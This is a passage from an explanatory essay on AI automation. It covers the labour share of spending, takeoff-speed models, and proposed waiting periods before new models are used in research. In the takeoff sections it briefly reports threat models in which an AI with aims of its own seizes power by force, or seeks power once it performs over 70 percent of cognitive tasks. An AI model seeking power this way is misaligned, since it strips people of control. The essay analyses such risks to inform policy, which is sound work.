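|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 9 percent |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 20 percent |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 52 percent |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 99 percent |

Between K = 5 and K = 10, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but the value of each additional unit falls by a factor of nearly 150. Almost all spending goes to human services, even though people don't enjoy them any more than before. The same thing happens with any function that caps what machine-made goods can add, even if machines build all the machines.

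Labour's share falls from 29 percent at K = 0.1 to 9 percent at K = 1, then starts to climb. In this model, a long decline in the labour share early in automation would not be evidence of where it ends up.

Human services are also a luxury here, meaning that people spend a larger share of their budget on them as that budget grows. At K = 5, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none. The average person spends 52 percent of their budget on them, and the share approaches five sixths for the very rich.

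### Why Trammell expects machines to win

Trammell doesn't believe this model describes the future. It treats everything machines can provide as a single good that people eventually have enough of, and human work as the only thing that stays scarce.

Many other things will also stay scarce, including historical artefacts, natural beaches, clear flight paths for private jets and patented products. Some machine-made goods may keep their share of spending because people use them to compete. A company buys marketing partly to outdo its rivals' marketing. If every company doubles its marketing and the price of each unit halves as a result, marketing still takes the same share of spending, so labour's share can't reach 100 percent. Military equipment could take a growing share if the side that spends most almost always wins.

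Human services also take up customers' time. People spend more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. As machine-made entertainment improves, an evening at the theatre means missing something better. Trammell represents this with another function:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of their time that people spend on human services, and N is the quality of what machines provide. Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, people are best off spending no time on human services, even free ones. If N is 2, this happens when K reaches about 0.7.

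The switch is so complete because, in the formula, the twentieth hour with a human is as valuable as the first. If people cared most about the first few hours each week, they would keep those and give up the rest. Trammell also compares robot taxis with human drivers. One reader objected that the human is essential to some services, and wrote that a robot tantra workshop is "not a tantra workshop at all".

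Some human work takes up hardly any of the customer's time. Trammell notes that a musician can spend years writing a song that a listener enjoys in a few minutes. He also considers a machine-made sweater with one human stitch. The stitch takes none of the wearer's time and makes the sweater no less comfortable, but he doubts many people would care about it.

### Songs, sodas and new inventions

Trammell's most important reason is the invention of new products. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, when few people sang for a living. They might have reasoned that people would get better at producing horses, cheese and yurts and eventually have enough of them, while singing a song would always take the same amount of time. They would then have predicted that the share of spending going to songs would approach 100 percent. A thousand years later that share is still close to zero,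 which Trammell thinks is mostly because people invented cars, smartphones and other things that no number of horses could replace.

Recording also helped keep spending on songs low, since one singer can now reach millions of listeners. Singers received little of the world's income, but workers as a whole received a great deal because people were needed to make nearly everything else. The Mongolian example therefore shows that new products can stop human performance from taking over the economy, but not that they reduce the labour share. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) presents a model in which labour keeps a substantial share of income through centuries of automation because demand moves to more sophisticated goods. Trammell expects a different result once machines can both invent the new goods and make them.

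In his model, inventions raise the ceiling on what machine-made goods can add to people's lives. He calls the ceiling N:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

If we measure machine-made goods in units a tenth as large and keep L at 1, N = 10 gives the same results as the original function.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Ceiling (N) | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 52 percent |
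| 100 | 10 | 99 percent |
| 100 | 20 | 35 percent |
| 500 | 100 | 10 percent |

If machine-made goods double and nobody invents anything, labour's share rises from 52 to 99 percent. If inventions also double the ceiling, labour's share falls to 35 percent. It stays at 52 percent if the ceiling rises by about 76 percent. The outcome therefore depends on whether inventions raise the ceiling almost as fast as production grows. Trammell expects that they will, because superintelligent machines would have a nearly unlimited range of things to invent. He says people could also invent new kinds of performance or care, but only within the limits of what a human can do.

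He uses soft drinks to show how competitors respond to scarcity. If Coke and 7Up were the only sodas, and the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, Coke would eventually take a growing share of soda spending. In reality, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today, even though the company could restrict supply to keep its price up. Its rivals kept introducing new drinks instead of flooding the market with one.

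This comparison works only if being human is like having a particular flavour, whose absence other flavours can make up for. Trammell thinks it usually is, though he concedes that even a quintillion-dollar effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. Human workers could also respond as Coca-Cola did when it introduced new drinks such as Diet Coke, by offering services that don't exist yet.

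Trammell's last argument against Imas is based on status competition. Rich people can impress each other by hiring staff, but also by owning productive things, such as sports teams, newspapers, Twitter (which Elon Musk bought) and the space companies of Musk and Jeff Bezos. In the purest case, people compete to be the richest. Those who do this keep investing their money while others spend it on entourages, so they should come to own a growing share of the world's wealth.

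### Where they answer each other

Imas replied that he was asking where spending and jobs go in rich countries as AI makes commodities cheap, while Trammell was asking about the very long run. In a comment below the essay, Trammell answered that his analysis must then be the relevant one for the labour share, because AI will also speed up the invention of new products, which Imas's model leaves out.

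The same omission weakens the comparison between rich and poor households. Today's rich and poor choose from the same range of products, so the comparison shows how people spend more money when no new products are available. Trammell asks whether one could predict how much an American on $40,000 spends on human service today by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income. The medieval person might have spent the money on servants and musicians, while the American buys products that didn't exist then, such as a car and a phone.

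This is a strong objection to Imas's use of billionaires' handmade clothes and hand-prepared food as a guide to the future. It is weaker against the claim that the relational sector will grow over the next decade or two, because the range of products changes less in that time.

They also interpret the decline of artisans differently. Imas thinks factories put most weavers and cabinetmakers out of business because most households couldn't afford handmade goods. A factory shirt met the basic need at a tiny fraction of the price. Once the basics are cheap enough, he expects people to return to things made by someone they know something about. The decline could also be evidence that people don't value human work much when a machine-made version is available.

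Spending may return to human-made goods, but it is hard to say when that should begin. Many people in rich countries could already afford a few handmade shirts in place of a drawer full of factory ones, but few choose them. Imas could say that they still aren't rich enough. On Trammell's account, they might never feel rich enough, because there is always something new to buy.

They debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Imas again set performers aside and described a doctor's job. Machines have taken over the doctor's paperwork and phone calls, but patients still pay the doctor to deliver the diagnosis and support them. If patients pay more to have a human do this, the whole job belongs to the relational sector. This example answers the objection that performers earn a negligible share of income, but it makes the relational sector's size depend on a premium that nobody has measured.

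Imas also accepted Trammell's main point in principle. He said the labour share goes to zero if new machine-made products arrive fast enough and human services don't become more varied. Trammell's central prediction was that spending on human performers would stay low, but he said it "could go either way". They disagree more about how fast the variety of machine-made products and human services will grow than about the logic.

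Patel asked Imas what the richest people do with their money. Mark Zuckerberg pays martial arts instructors, but most of his wealth stays invested in Meta. Imas replied that past tycoons eventually spent their fortunes or gave them away, often to win admiration, and that investing becomes less attractive when capital is plentiful. Trammell said that heirs and foundations had broken up old fortunes, but that this might stop if the owners lived much longer. Investment has also supported workers until now because building a factory takes labour, but if robots build the factories, an owner who never stops reinvesting need not pay anyone.

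### Pay, jobs and the labour share

Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once pay, jobs and the labour share are considered separately. The table shows a small economy today and three ways it could look after its income has grown 20-fold, with no change in the general price level.

| | People employed | Average pay | National income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | $60,000 | $10 million | 60 percent |
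| Many relational jobs | 80 | $250,000 | $200 million | 10 percent |
| A few stars | 5 | $4 million | $200 million | 10 percent |
| Human services as a dominant luxury | 60 | $2 million | $200 million | 60 percent |

The second row fits nearly everything Imas says. In it, most people still work and each earns about four times as much as before, while the labour share falls by five sixths. Trammell could also accept this row, as a stage in the labour share's fall to zero. His main concern is who will own and control the future, and he says that a labour share stuck below 5 percent would raise almost the same problem as one that approached zero.

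The third row has the same labour share as the second, but 95 of the 100 people have lost their jobs. Trammell warns that a few top entertainers could keep the labour share up this way. The labour share alone therefore can't show whether the relational sector provides work for ordinary people.

Shifts in demand can also affect pay and hours differently. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* examines how changes in household incomes affected the American labour market between 1980 and 2016, as richer households bought more from sectors that employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers. It estimates that this effect explains 42 percent of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages but only 26 percent of the rise in their share of hours worked.

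### What evidence would separate the two views?

Researchers could track spending by households at a fixed level of real income over several decades. If Trammell is right, the share these households spend on human services should fall as new products appear, by enough to offset the effect of rising incomes. The income effect should be larger if Imas is right. Hubmer found that the labour content of spending fell over time for households with a given real income, which favours Trammell. But Hubmer counted all labour, so the fall could have come entirely from work that customers didn't care whether a human did.

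A count of new products would test Trammell's explanation more directly. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2017) used barcodes to track products in American shops from 2004 to 2013 and found that variety grew faster for richer households. Services such as therapy and dance lessons don't have barcodes, so a similar study of them would need other records. It could measure how much people spend on things that didn't exist ten years earlier, and how much of that money pays for a person's presence.

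On the podcast, Imas proposed offering people several versions of the same service, such as a doctor's appointment in which machines do everything and one in which a human does a single task. The difference in what they would pay is the human premium for that task. His theory also holds only if people spend a larger share of their budget on this premium as they get richer, so the study would need participants with very different incomes.

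The price of computing power is an early sign of whether people are running out of uses for machines. Patel says renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more than it did three years ago, although better chips are now available. New uses for AI seem to be keeping up with the supply of chips, as Trammell's argument requires. However, this demand comes from an economy that still needs workers almost everywhere. Trammell points out that even for American computers and electronics, only about half of the value goes to capital across the whole supply chain, so nobody has yet seen how people spend their money when machines can make such goods without human labour.

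## Would human-only tasks slow an AI takeoff?

If people refused to buy songs from machines, GDP might grow more slowly, but AI's abilities could keep growing just as fast. A model of takeoff can predict growth in either GDP or AI's abilities. Human-only tasks affect the two very differently, because people often care who sings to them or nurses them but seldom care who designed the chip in their phone.

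### Capability and impact

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact on the world. He measures the capabilities takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. One of his measures of the impact takeoff is the time annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent.

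Davidson points out that the takeoff in AI capabilities could be faster or slower than the takeoff in economic impact. Regulation might keep very capable AI out of most of the economy for decades. In an extreme case, it might keep AI's economic effect close to zero, with no warning in GDP, until an AI with aims of its own suddenly took power by force.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect human-level AI soon but think it will change the real world slowly. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace would fit into one calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. A preference for live human musicians would hardly affect this number, but slow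 laboratory tests might.

Preferences for human work rarely extend far down a supply chain. A concertgoer may insist on a human violinist without caring who made the violin's strings or wrote the software for the lights. In the Forethought essay, Trammell expects machines to build machines once they have all the abilities of the human mind and body, unless people strongly want human work deep in the supply chain. Some shoppers care about stages of production they can't see, as when they pay extra for fair-trade coffee. But this would protect chip designers only if shoppers also cared whether a human laid out a chip's circuits.

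A preference for human work is even less likely to affect AI research, because the main buyer of a better training method is the company that will use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it wouldn't be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues report. If that is roughly right, a leading developer is already using AI for research wherever it helps.

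### Machines that build machines

Most growth models have a single kind of output, which people can either consume or turn into new machines. If producing it requires a human-only task, a shortage of nurses holds back robot factories as much as hospitals. Trammell avoids this by giving consumption and machine-building separate equations:

consumption = u(machines serving consumers, human work)

machines next year = machines this year × (1 + sA − δ)

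The function u converts machine and human services into consumption. A fraction s of the machines build more machines, while the rest serve consumers. A is how many machines one machine could build in a year if it did nothing else, and δ is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. Human work appears only in the first equation, so a shortage of it can't slow the growth of machines.

The following example shows how far the two can diverge. It uses the function from Trammell's model of a mild preference for human services, in which machine-made goods can add at most 10 to wellbeing and human services at most 1. Suppose half the machines build one new machine each per year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. The stock then grows by 40 percent a year (0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4). Each person starts with two machines and always gets one unit of human services.

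| Year | Machines per person | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6.95 |
| 5 | 11 | 10.59 |
| 10 | 58 | 10.63 |
| 20 | 1,673 | 10.63 |

Between years 5 and 20, the number of machines grows about 156-fold, while consumption rises by less than half a percent. After that, only more human services could add anything noticeable, and even an unlimited amount would add just 0.37. New inventions could raise the limit on what machines contribute, as Trammell expects, but the machines multiply at the same rate whether or not consumers benefit.

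Trammell notes that machines and equipment have become much cheaper relative to consumer goods in recent decades, which gives some support to the split between the two equations. But A is a constant in his equation, which means that energy, ore and land never run short and permits never cause delays. If the law required an official to approve every power station, human work would enter the second equation too, even if consumers didn't care about it.

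### Tasks that AI can't do in Davidson's model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his report, predicts AI's abilities from the *effective compute* used to train it, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For the largest training run, he calculates it like this:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

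Better AI leads to still better AI by speeding up research on algorithms and chips and by making the world richer, which leaves more money to spend on AI. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 percent of them.

He uses separate task models for algorithm research, chip research and GDP, partly because they depend on physical equipment to different degrees. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he imagines an unlimited supply of AI that can do all cognitive work, but no extra equipment. His "wild guess" is that GDP would rise about 6-fold, while chip research would speed up about 100-fold. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which makes takeoff faster.

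A preference for human singers or nurses would directly affect only GDP. It could slow AI progress by leaving less money for chips, but this effect is small. Davidson assumes that spending on chips grows by 22 percent a year when GDP grows by 3 percent, and that each additional percentage point of GDP growth adds a point to spending growth. If human-only services hold GDP growth to 5 percent instead of 20, spending on chips grows by 24 percent a year instead of 39. If algorithm quality and computing power per dollar both double that year, effective compute grows 5.0-fold instead of 5.6-fold.

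Even this probably overstates the loss. Davidson thinks AI would be used disproportionately to make chips, so chip production could accelerate much more than GDP. In Trammell's equations, a shortage of musicians would not slow chip production at all.

Reserving tasks within AI research would matter more. If AI takes over a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. Davidson calculates that the amount of research done per year then rises to at least 1/(1 − x) times its former level. His best guess is that unlimited AI on the automated tasks can raise it to 1/(1 − x)³ times that level, which matches the formula for the output ceiling with an elasticity of substitution of two thirds.

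| Research tasks AI does | Minimum increase | Maximum increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50 percent | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75 percent | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| 90 percent | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

The last row applies his formula to a case in which a tenth of research tasks are human-only. Even then, a very large acceleration is possible. The increases are short-term, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

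AI also starts to drive progress well before it can do every task. Using a simpler version of the model without bottlenecks, Davidson estimates that once AI performs about a quarter of the cognitive tasks in algorithm or chip research, it contributes more to the growth of research effort than extra people and money do. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45 percent of cognitive tasks in the whole economy. He expects bottlenecks to raise these thresholds somewhat, but they would still be far from 100 percent.

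In Davidson's model, no cognitive task stays human forever. People do each one until AI can take it over, then move immediately to other tasks. Davidson acknowledges that slower moves between jobs would slow takeoff, but he expects this to matter less in AI research, which he thinks mostly determines the speed of a capabilities takeoff.

The only tasks permanently closed to AI are those that equipment performs, such as running physical experiments. A human-only task would also be closed to AI, but the number of people grows slowly, whereas factories can produce more equipment. A human-only task that was essential to research would therefore limit it more in the long run than a shortage of laboratories would.

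### If 100 percent never arrives

Davidson ran the simulation many times with different plausible inputs. The table shows how many years AI took to go from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks.

| | Whole economy | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth of runs | 0.8 years or less | 1.6 years or less |
| Median | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Slowest tenth of runs | 12.5 years or more | 14.6 years or more |

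The AI research figures are higher because AI reaches 20 percent of research tasks earlier, when progress is still fairly slow. By the time it can do 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, it may already do most of the research.

These medians date from 2023. The same model's median date for AI that can do all cognitive work was 2043, and Davidson judged at the time that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of such work.

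They also cover only the runs that reached 100 percent by 2100. If clients' insistence on human counsellors kept counselling from ever counting as automatable, no run would reach 100 percent and there would be no median to report, even if AI were improving as quickly as before.

The simulation can't produce this result, because Davidson translates each percentage of tasks into an amount of training, and no amount of training corresponds to a client's refusal to see an AI counsellor. In his central scenario, AI can do 20 percent of tasks after a training run equivalent to 10³² calculations with 2020 algorithms, and 100 percent after 10³⁶.

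Davidson chose 20 percent as the starting point because 5 percent might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, while by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the world. The endpoint could similarly be set at 90 or 95 percent, which human-only tasks would be less likely to make unreachable. Another of his measures, which needs no final percentage, is the time between AI doubling the world's cognitive output and AI multiplying it tenfold, compared with what people would produce alone.

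Some risks from AI could arise before full automation. Davidson guesses that AI would probably need to perform more than 70 percent of cognitive tasks before it could threaten human survival by seeking power. He thinks this would include nearly all the tasks in one or more broad areas, such as AI research, hacking or military strategy. Reserving nursing and sport for humans would not keep AI below that level.

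### Two later models

*GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, models both AI development and the wider economy. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Users can change assumptions such as how easily AI can make up for a shortage of human work and how much compute full automation requires.

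In *GATE*, the fraction of tasks that AI can take over depends on how much compute goes into training and running AI. That calculation doesn't include laws that reserve judging for judges or legal practice for lawyers. The demand side also leaves out differences in people's preferences and changes in what they buy as they get richer, so human services can't become a luxury in the model.

Davidson assumes that displaced workers move straight into other tasks, while GATE lets users choose between that and having them leave the workforce permanently. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, which could roughly stand in for human-only work. But because GATE has only one kind of output, the fixed resource would limit all of it, and so limit the money available for new data centres. GATE would then overestimate how much a preference for human nurses slows AI, for the same reason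 that led Trammell to use two equations.

The AI Futures Project's model concentrates on AI research. One of its milestones is the "Automated Coder", which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this requires, the forecasters prefer to start from how much AI speeds up engineers today. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect from an Automated Coder.

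A patient's wish for a human nurse doesn't affect any of this. Customers' preferences could affect the forecast through another method, which uses AI companies' revenue. If many people refused to pay for AI therapy, revenue would be lower for the same level of AI ability, and a forecaster who relied on it might predict that automated coding will arrive later than it does.

### Credit, review and delay

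Since customers have little reason to insist on human AI researchers, only laws or institutions could reserve research tasks for humans for long. Some institutional rules reserve the credit for a discovery but still let AI do the work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets AI help write the papers for its 2027 meeting but requires a human author to explain each one. If an AI system found a faster algorithm, a company could use it the same day, even if nobody could explain it well enough for the conference.

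A compulsory human review inside the research process could slow AI progress much more. Suppose developing and testing a new model takes 20 weeks, including 2 weeks in which people must review the results before anyone can build on them. AI then speeds up everything except the review.

| Speed of the other work | Length of the cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20 weeks | 1× |
| 10× | 1.8 + 2 = 3.8 weeks | 5.3× |
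| 100× | 0.18 + 2 = 2.18 weeks | 9.2× |
| 1,000× | 0.018 + 2 = 2.018 weeks | 9.9× |

When the other work goes 100 times faster, the whole cycle goes only about 9 times faster, and no improvement in AI can make it more than 10 times faster. Ten successive models would take almost 22 weeks, of which 20 would be review. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with more processors when some of its steps can't be divided among them.

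Davidson's formula allows a much larger speed-up, up to 1,000-fold, when a tenth of research tasks stay human. In his model, people whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones, and more work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work. Neither effect can shorten a review that must take two weeks. The right calculation therefore depends on whether the law requires a certain amount of human work, which more reviewers could finish sooner, or a fixed period.

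Companies would have good reasons to shorten a human review that has no fixed length, as employers in other fields have done. If AI prepared the material so well that people could finish in one working day, or 0.2 weeks, the cycle would take 0.38 weeks and the speed-up would be about 53. Companies could also run several projects at once. With ten teams of reviewers, a company would finish ten independent projects every 2.18 weeks. Running projects in parallel wouldn't help where reviewers must approve each model before it can build the next one.

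### A waiting period for new models

The most prominent proposal to slow that loop comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would require AI companies to assess the risks of new frontier models and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test the models. The government could block a company from training or using a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

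Amodei would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models builds the next without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

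A waiting period can slow research without making any research task human-only. AI could do all the research before and after the wait and run many of the safety tests during it, but working faster wouldn't shorten the wait, just as it wouldn't shorten the two-week review in the example. If all research stopped for 60 days, or about 8.6 weeks, a 20-week cycle that AI had shortened to 0.2 weeks would take 8.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 2.3 times instead of 100.

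However, research wouldn't stop during the wait. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that researchers would carry on with the best AI already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. If work stopped for 60 days after each of six new AI models, superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would be delayed by 360 days. Because work would continue, they estimate a total delay of 126 days, or 37 days if each wait lasted 14 days.

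Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar estimates:

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from the same model. Lifland describes his own as very uncertain. He also assumes, generously, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

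Delaying some other part of the process can have much less effect. Lifland's model suggests that if a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, were delayed by six weeks while other research continued, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. He thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

Most of the published criticism comes from people who want a much longer delay. Amodei argued in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he should have written 85 instead of 50. Mowshowitz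 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the high safety standards Anthropic aspires to "woefully inadequate", but supports Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules.

Lifland supports outside testing and finds the waiting period promising, but he thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research than block a model until its developer shows it is safe, partly because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

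Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation, which some people consider excessive, has led to accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. A compulsory delay could protect established companies if it were harder on newcomers. But it could also hurt the leaders most, since they have the new frontier models to hold back.

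Any such rule also has to cover companies that might get ahead by ignoring it. Lifland thinks the United States' lead over China is far too short for the long slowdown he wants, so he considers international coordination necessary. In the review example, a company under the rule needs 2.18 weeks per cycle, while a foreign rival with equally good AI and no required review would need 0.18 weeks, or little more than a day.

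## How long will human-only tasks stay human?

Calculations about growth and takeoff usually treat a task's human-only status as permanent. Susskind thinks preferences and moral convictions could keep some paid work for people, but isn't sure that either will last.

Preferences for humans are vulnerable because few are absolute. Suppose a patient would keep her human doctor even if a machine missed one fewer cancer per thousand patients. She might still switch if it missed fifty fewer. Economists call a preference *lexicographic* if no improvement of this kind could outweigh it, just as a word beginning with B comes after every word beginning with A in a dictionary, whatever its later letters. Susskind thinks people are unlikely to have such preferences about doctors, or even about judges.

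People might also come to prefer machines. In 1979, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program would have to wander the world and live through joy and grief before it could write music as great composers did. Susskind imagines future listeners admiring a piece because an AI wrote it and it draws on more human experience than any one composer could have. The human premium for that music would be negative.

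Moral convictions about which tasks humans must do can withstand better machines only if they don't depend on results at all. The belief that only a human may condemn a human is one such conviction, but Susskind expects even people who hold it to have doubts as machines' results improve.

His argument about preferences applies more to medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, than to chess, where spectators want a human contest. The history of two occupations that machines took over supports this distinction.

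### Lift operators and cinema musicians

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) tracks the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census through to 2010. Many had disappeared by then, mostly because demand fell or a technology became obsolete. Only lift operators had disappeared largely because machines took over their work.

A driverless lift existed by 1900, but people who stepped in and saw no operator walked straight out, according to Henn (2015) in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. Henn says the public took more than 50 years to feel comfortable with the idea. However, *The Evolution of Elevators*, a history by Nichols, an engineer at the lift manufacturer Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950. The earlier machines may have been only partly automatic, in which case distrust explains less of the delay than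 Henn suggests. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* says operators were kept both because lifts still needed them for essential operations and because they made passengers feel safe.

In 1945, New York's elevator operators went on strike and kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change. To reassure the public, the industry ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding alone, and added a red stop button and recorded instructions for passengers.

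The number of lift operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to a union president quoted in *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*. The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year per operator. Some young women still wanted human company in the lift and refused to board until perhaps half a dozen people were inside, but other passengers could provide that company for free.

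Cinema musicians lost their jobs much faster. About 22,000 of them played in American cinemas in 1926, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), an article in a New York musicians' union magazine. Equipment for sound films cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year. The equipment therefore paid for itself in two to four months, compared with up to five years for the lifts. Most cinema musicians were out of work within about two years.

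Musicians in St. Louis went on strike in 1927 and won seven weeks of full pay without playing. The national union instead appealed to the public, spending over $500,000 on advertisements in which a sinister robot attacked music, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. In 1931, the union's president, Joseph Weber, predicted that the public would "tire of mechanical music" and want live music. The New York branch gave up its campaign against the cinemas in July 1937.

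Weekly cinema attendance had meanwhile risen from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, which shows that losing the orchestra didn't keep people away. It doesn't show that they preferred recorded music, because sound films also let them hear the actors speak, and few people could choose between live and recorded music for the same film.

### Why concerts survived

Concerts still employ musicians even though recorded music is available, because concertgoers pay to see and hear people perform. Cinema audiences paid to see a film and lift passengers wanted to reach their floor, so cinema musicians and lift operators were a means to those ends.

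Owners of cinemas and office buildings chose the machines and kept the savings. An elevator passenger who would gladly have paid a cent per ride for an operator had no way to do so. By contrast, a concert promoter who replaces the band with a recording soon finds out whether people will still buy tickets.

Nursing and childcare share features with both groups. Patients value a nurse's company for its own sake, but they don't go to hospital mainly for that, and they don't decide how many nurses to employ. Care work may therefore be less secure than its high scores in opinion surveys suggest.

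Bessen's count also misses losses like those of the cinema musicians, because "musician" remained an occupation after cinemas, one of its largest employers, stopped hiring. But he gives a reason for optimism about jobs that machines only partly take over. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labour of weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold so much better. If AI made therapy cheaper by doing everything except the session itself, therapists might similarly find more clients, provided that demand grew enough and the session stayed human.

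### Competition from those who do without people

A hotel owner who likes having a lift operator can keep one as long as the hotel makes enough money, but competition from a rival with lower costs may force the owner to let the operator go. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this kind of competition could weaken people's role throughout society without any AI seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to take part, for example as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over human labour and thought, they need people less, and people may lose influence even if they can still vote and choose what to buy.

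A company that insists on human managers may be slower and have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't. Makers of songs, stories and news compete for attention, and those who use AI can produce more and adapt it to their audience faster. States face pressure to automate administration and defence if their rivals do. These changes can reinforce each other, since people who lose economic power have less influence on politics. Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the advantages of AI is likely to fall behind.

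American musicians faced a small version of this problem in 1937, when James Petrillo, who ran the union's Chicago branch, banned its members from making recordings without the union's permission. The ban cost them $125,000 in recording and radio work, according to TIME's *Music*, presumably because musicians in other cities could do it. Petrillo was expected to press for a national ban, which would have been harder to avoid.

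The argument from competition is weaker where customers want a human. If diners prefer waiters, a restaurant that replaces its waiters with machines loses business to one that doesn't, so competition protects the job. The argument is also weaker where foreign rivals can't supply the service. A country with human judges in its criminal courts doesn't lose trials to a country with machine judges. It could lose commercial arbitration by requiring human arbitrators, because companies can often choose where to settle a dispute.

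*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion about human roles also depends on countries not agreeing to common limits. If all the major powers kept humans in charge of nuclear weapons, for example, none would fall behind the others by doing so. Such agreements are hard to reach and verify, but competition doesn't make them impossible.

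Competition also rewards companies that quietly use machines where customers expect people. A text-based counselling service could have AI write its replies and charge the usual price. Its clients would still want a human, and would believe they had one. A preference for humans could therefore stop keeping work in human hands, even if nobody's tastes changed. The risk is greatest where customers never see who does the work.

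### Professions, voters and rules that are hard to change

How long organised workers can delay automation depends on what they control. In 1953, a Chicago union with 4,000 lift operators and starters began a campaign against automatic lifts, according to the Pessimists Archive. But a building owner didn't need the union's permission to install one. Doctors and therapists are in a stronger position where the law requires a licence. Advisory Board (2026) reports that the American Medical Association called on Congress to act when a survey found that nearly one in five young Americans had asked chatbots for mental health advice.

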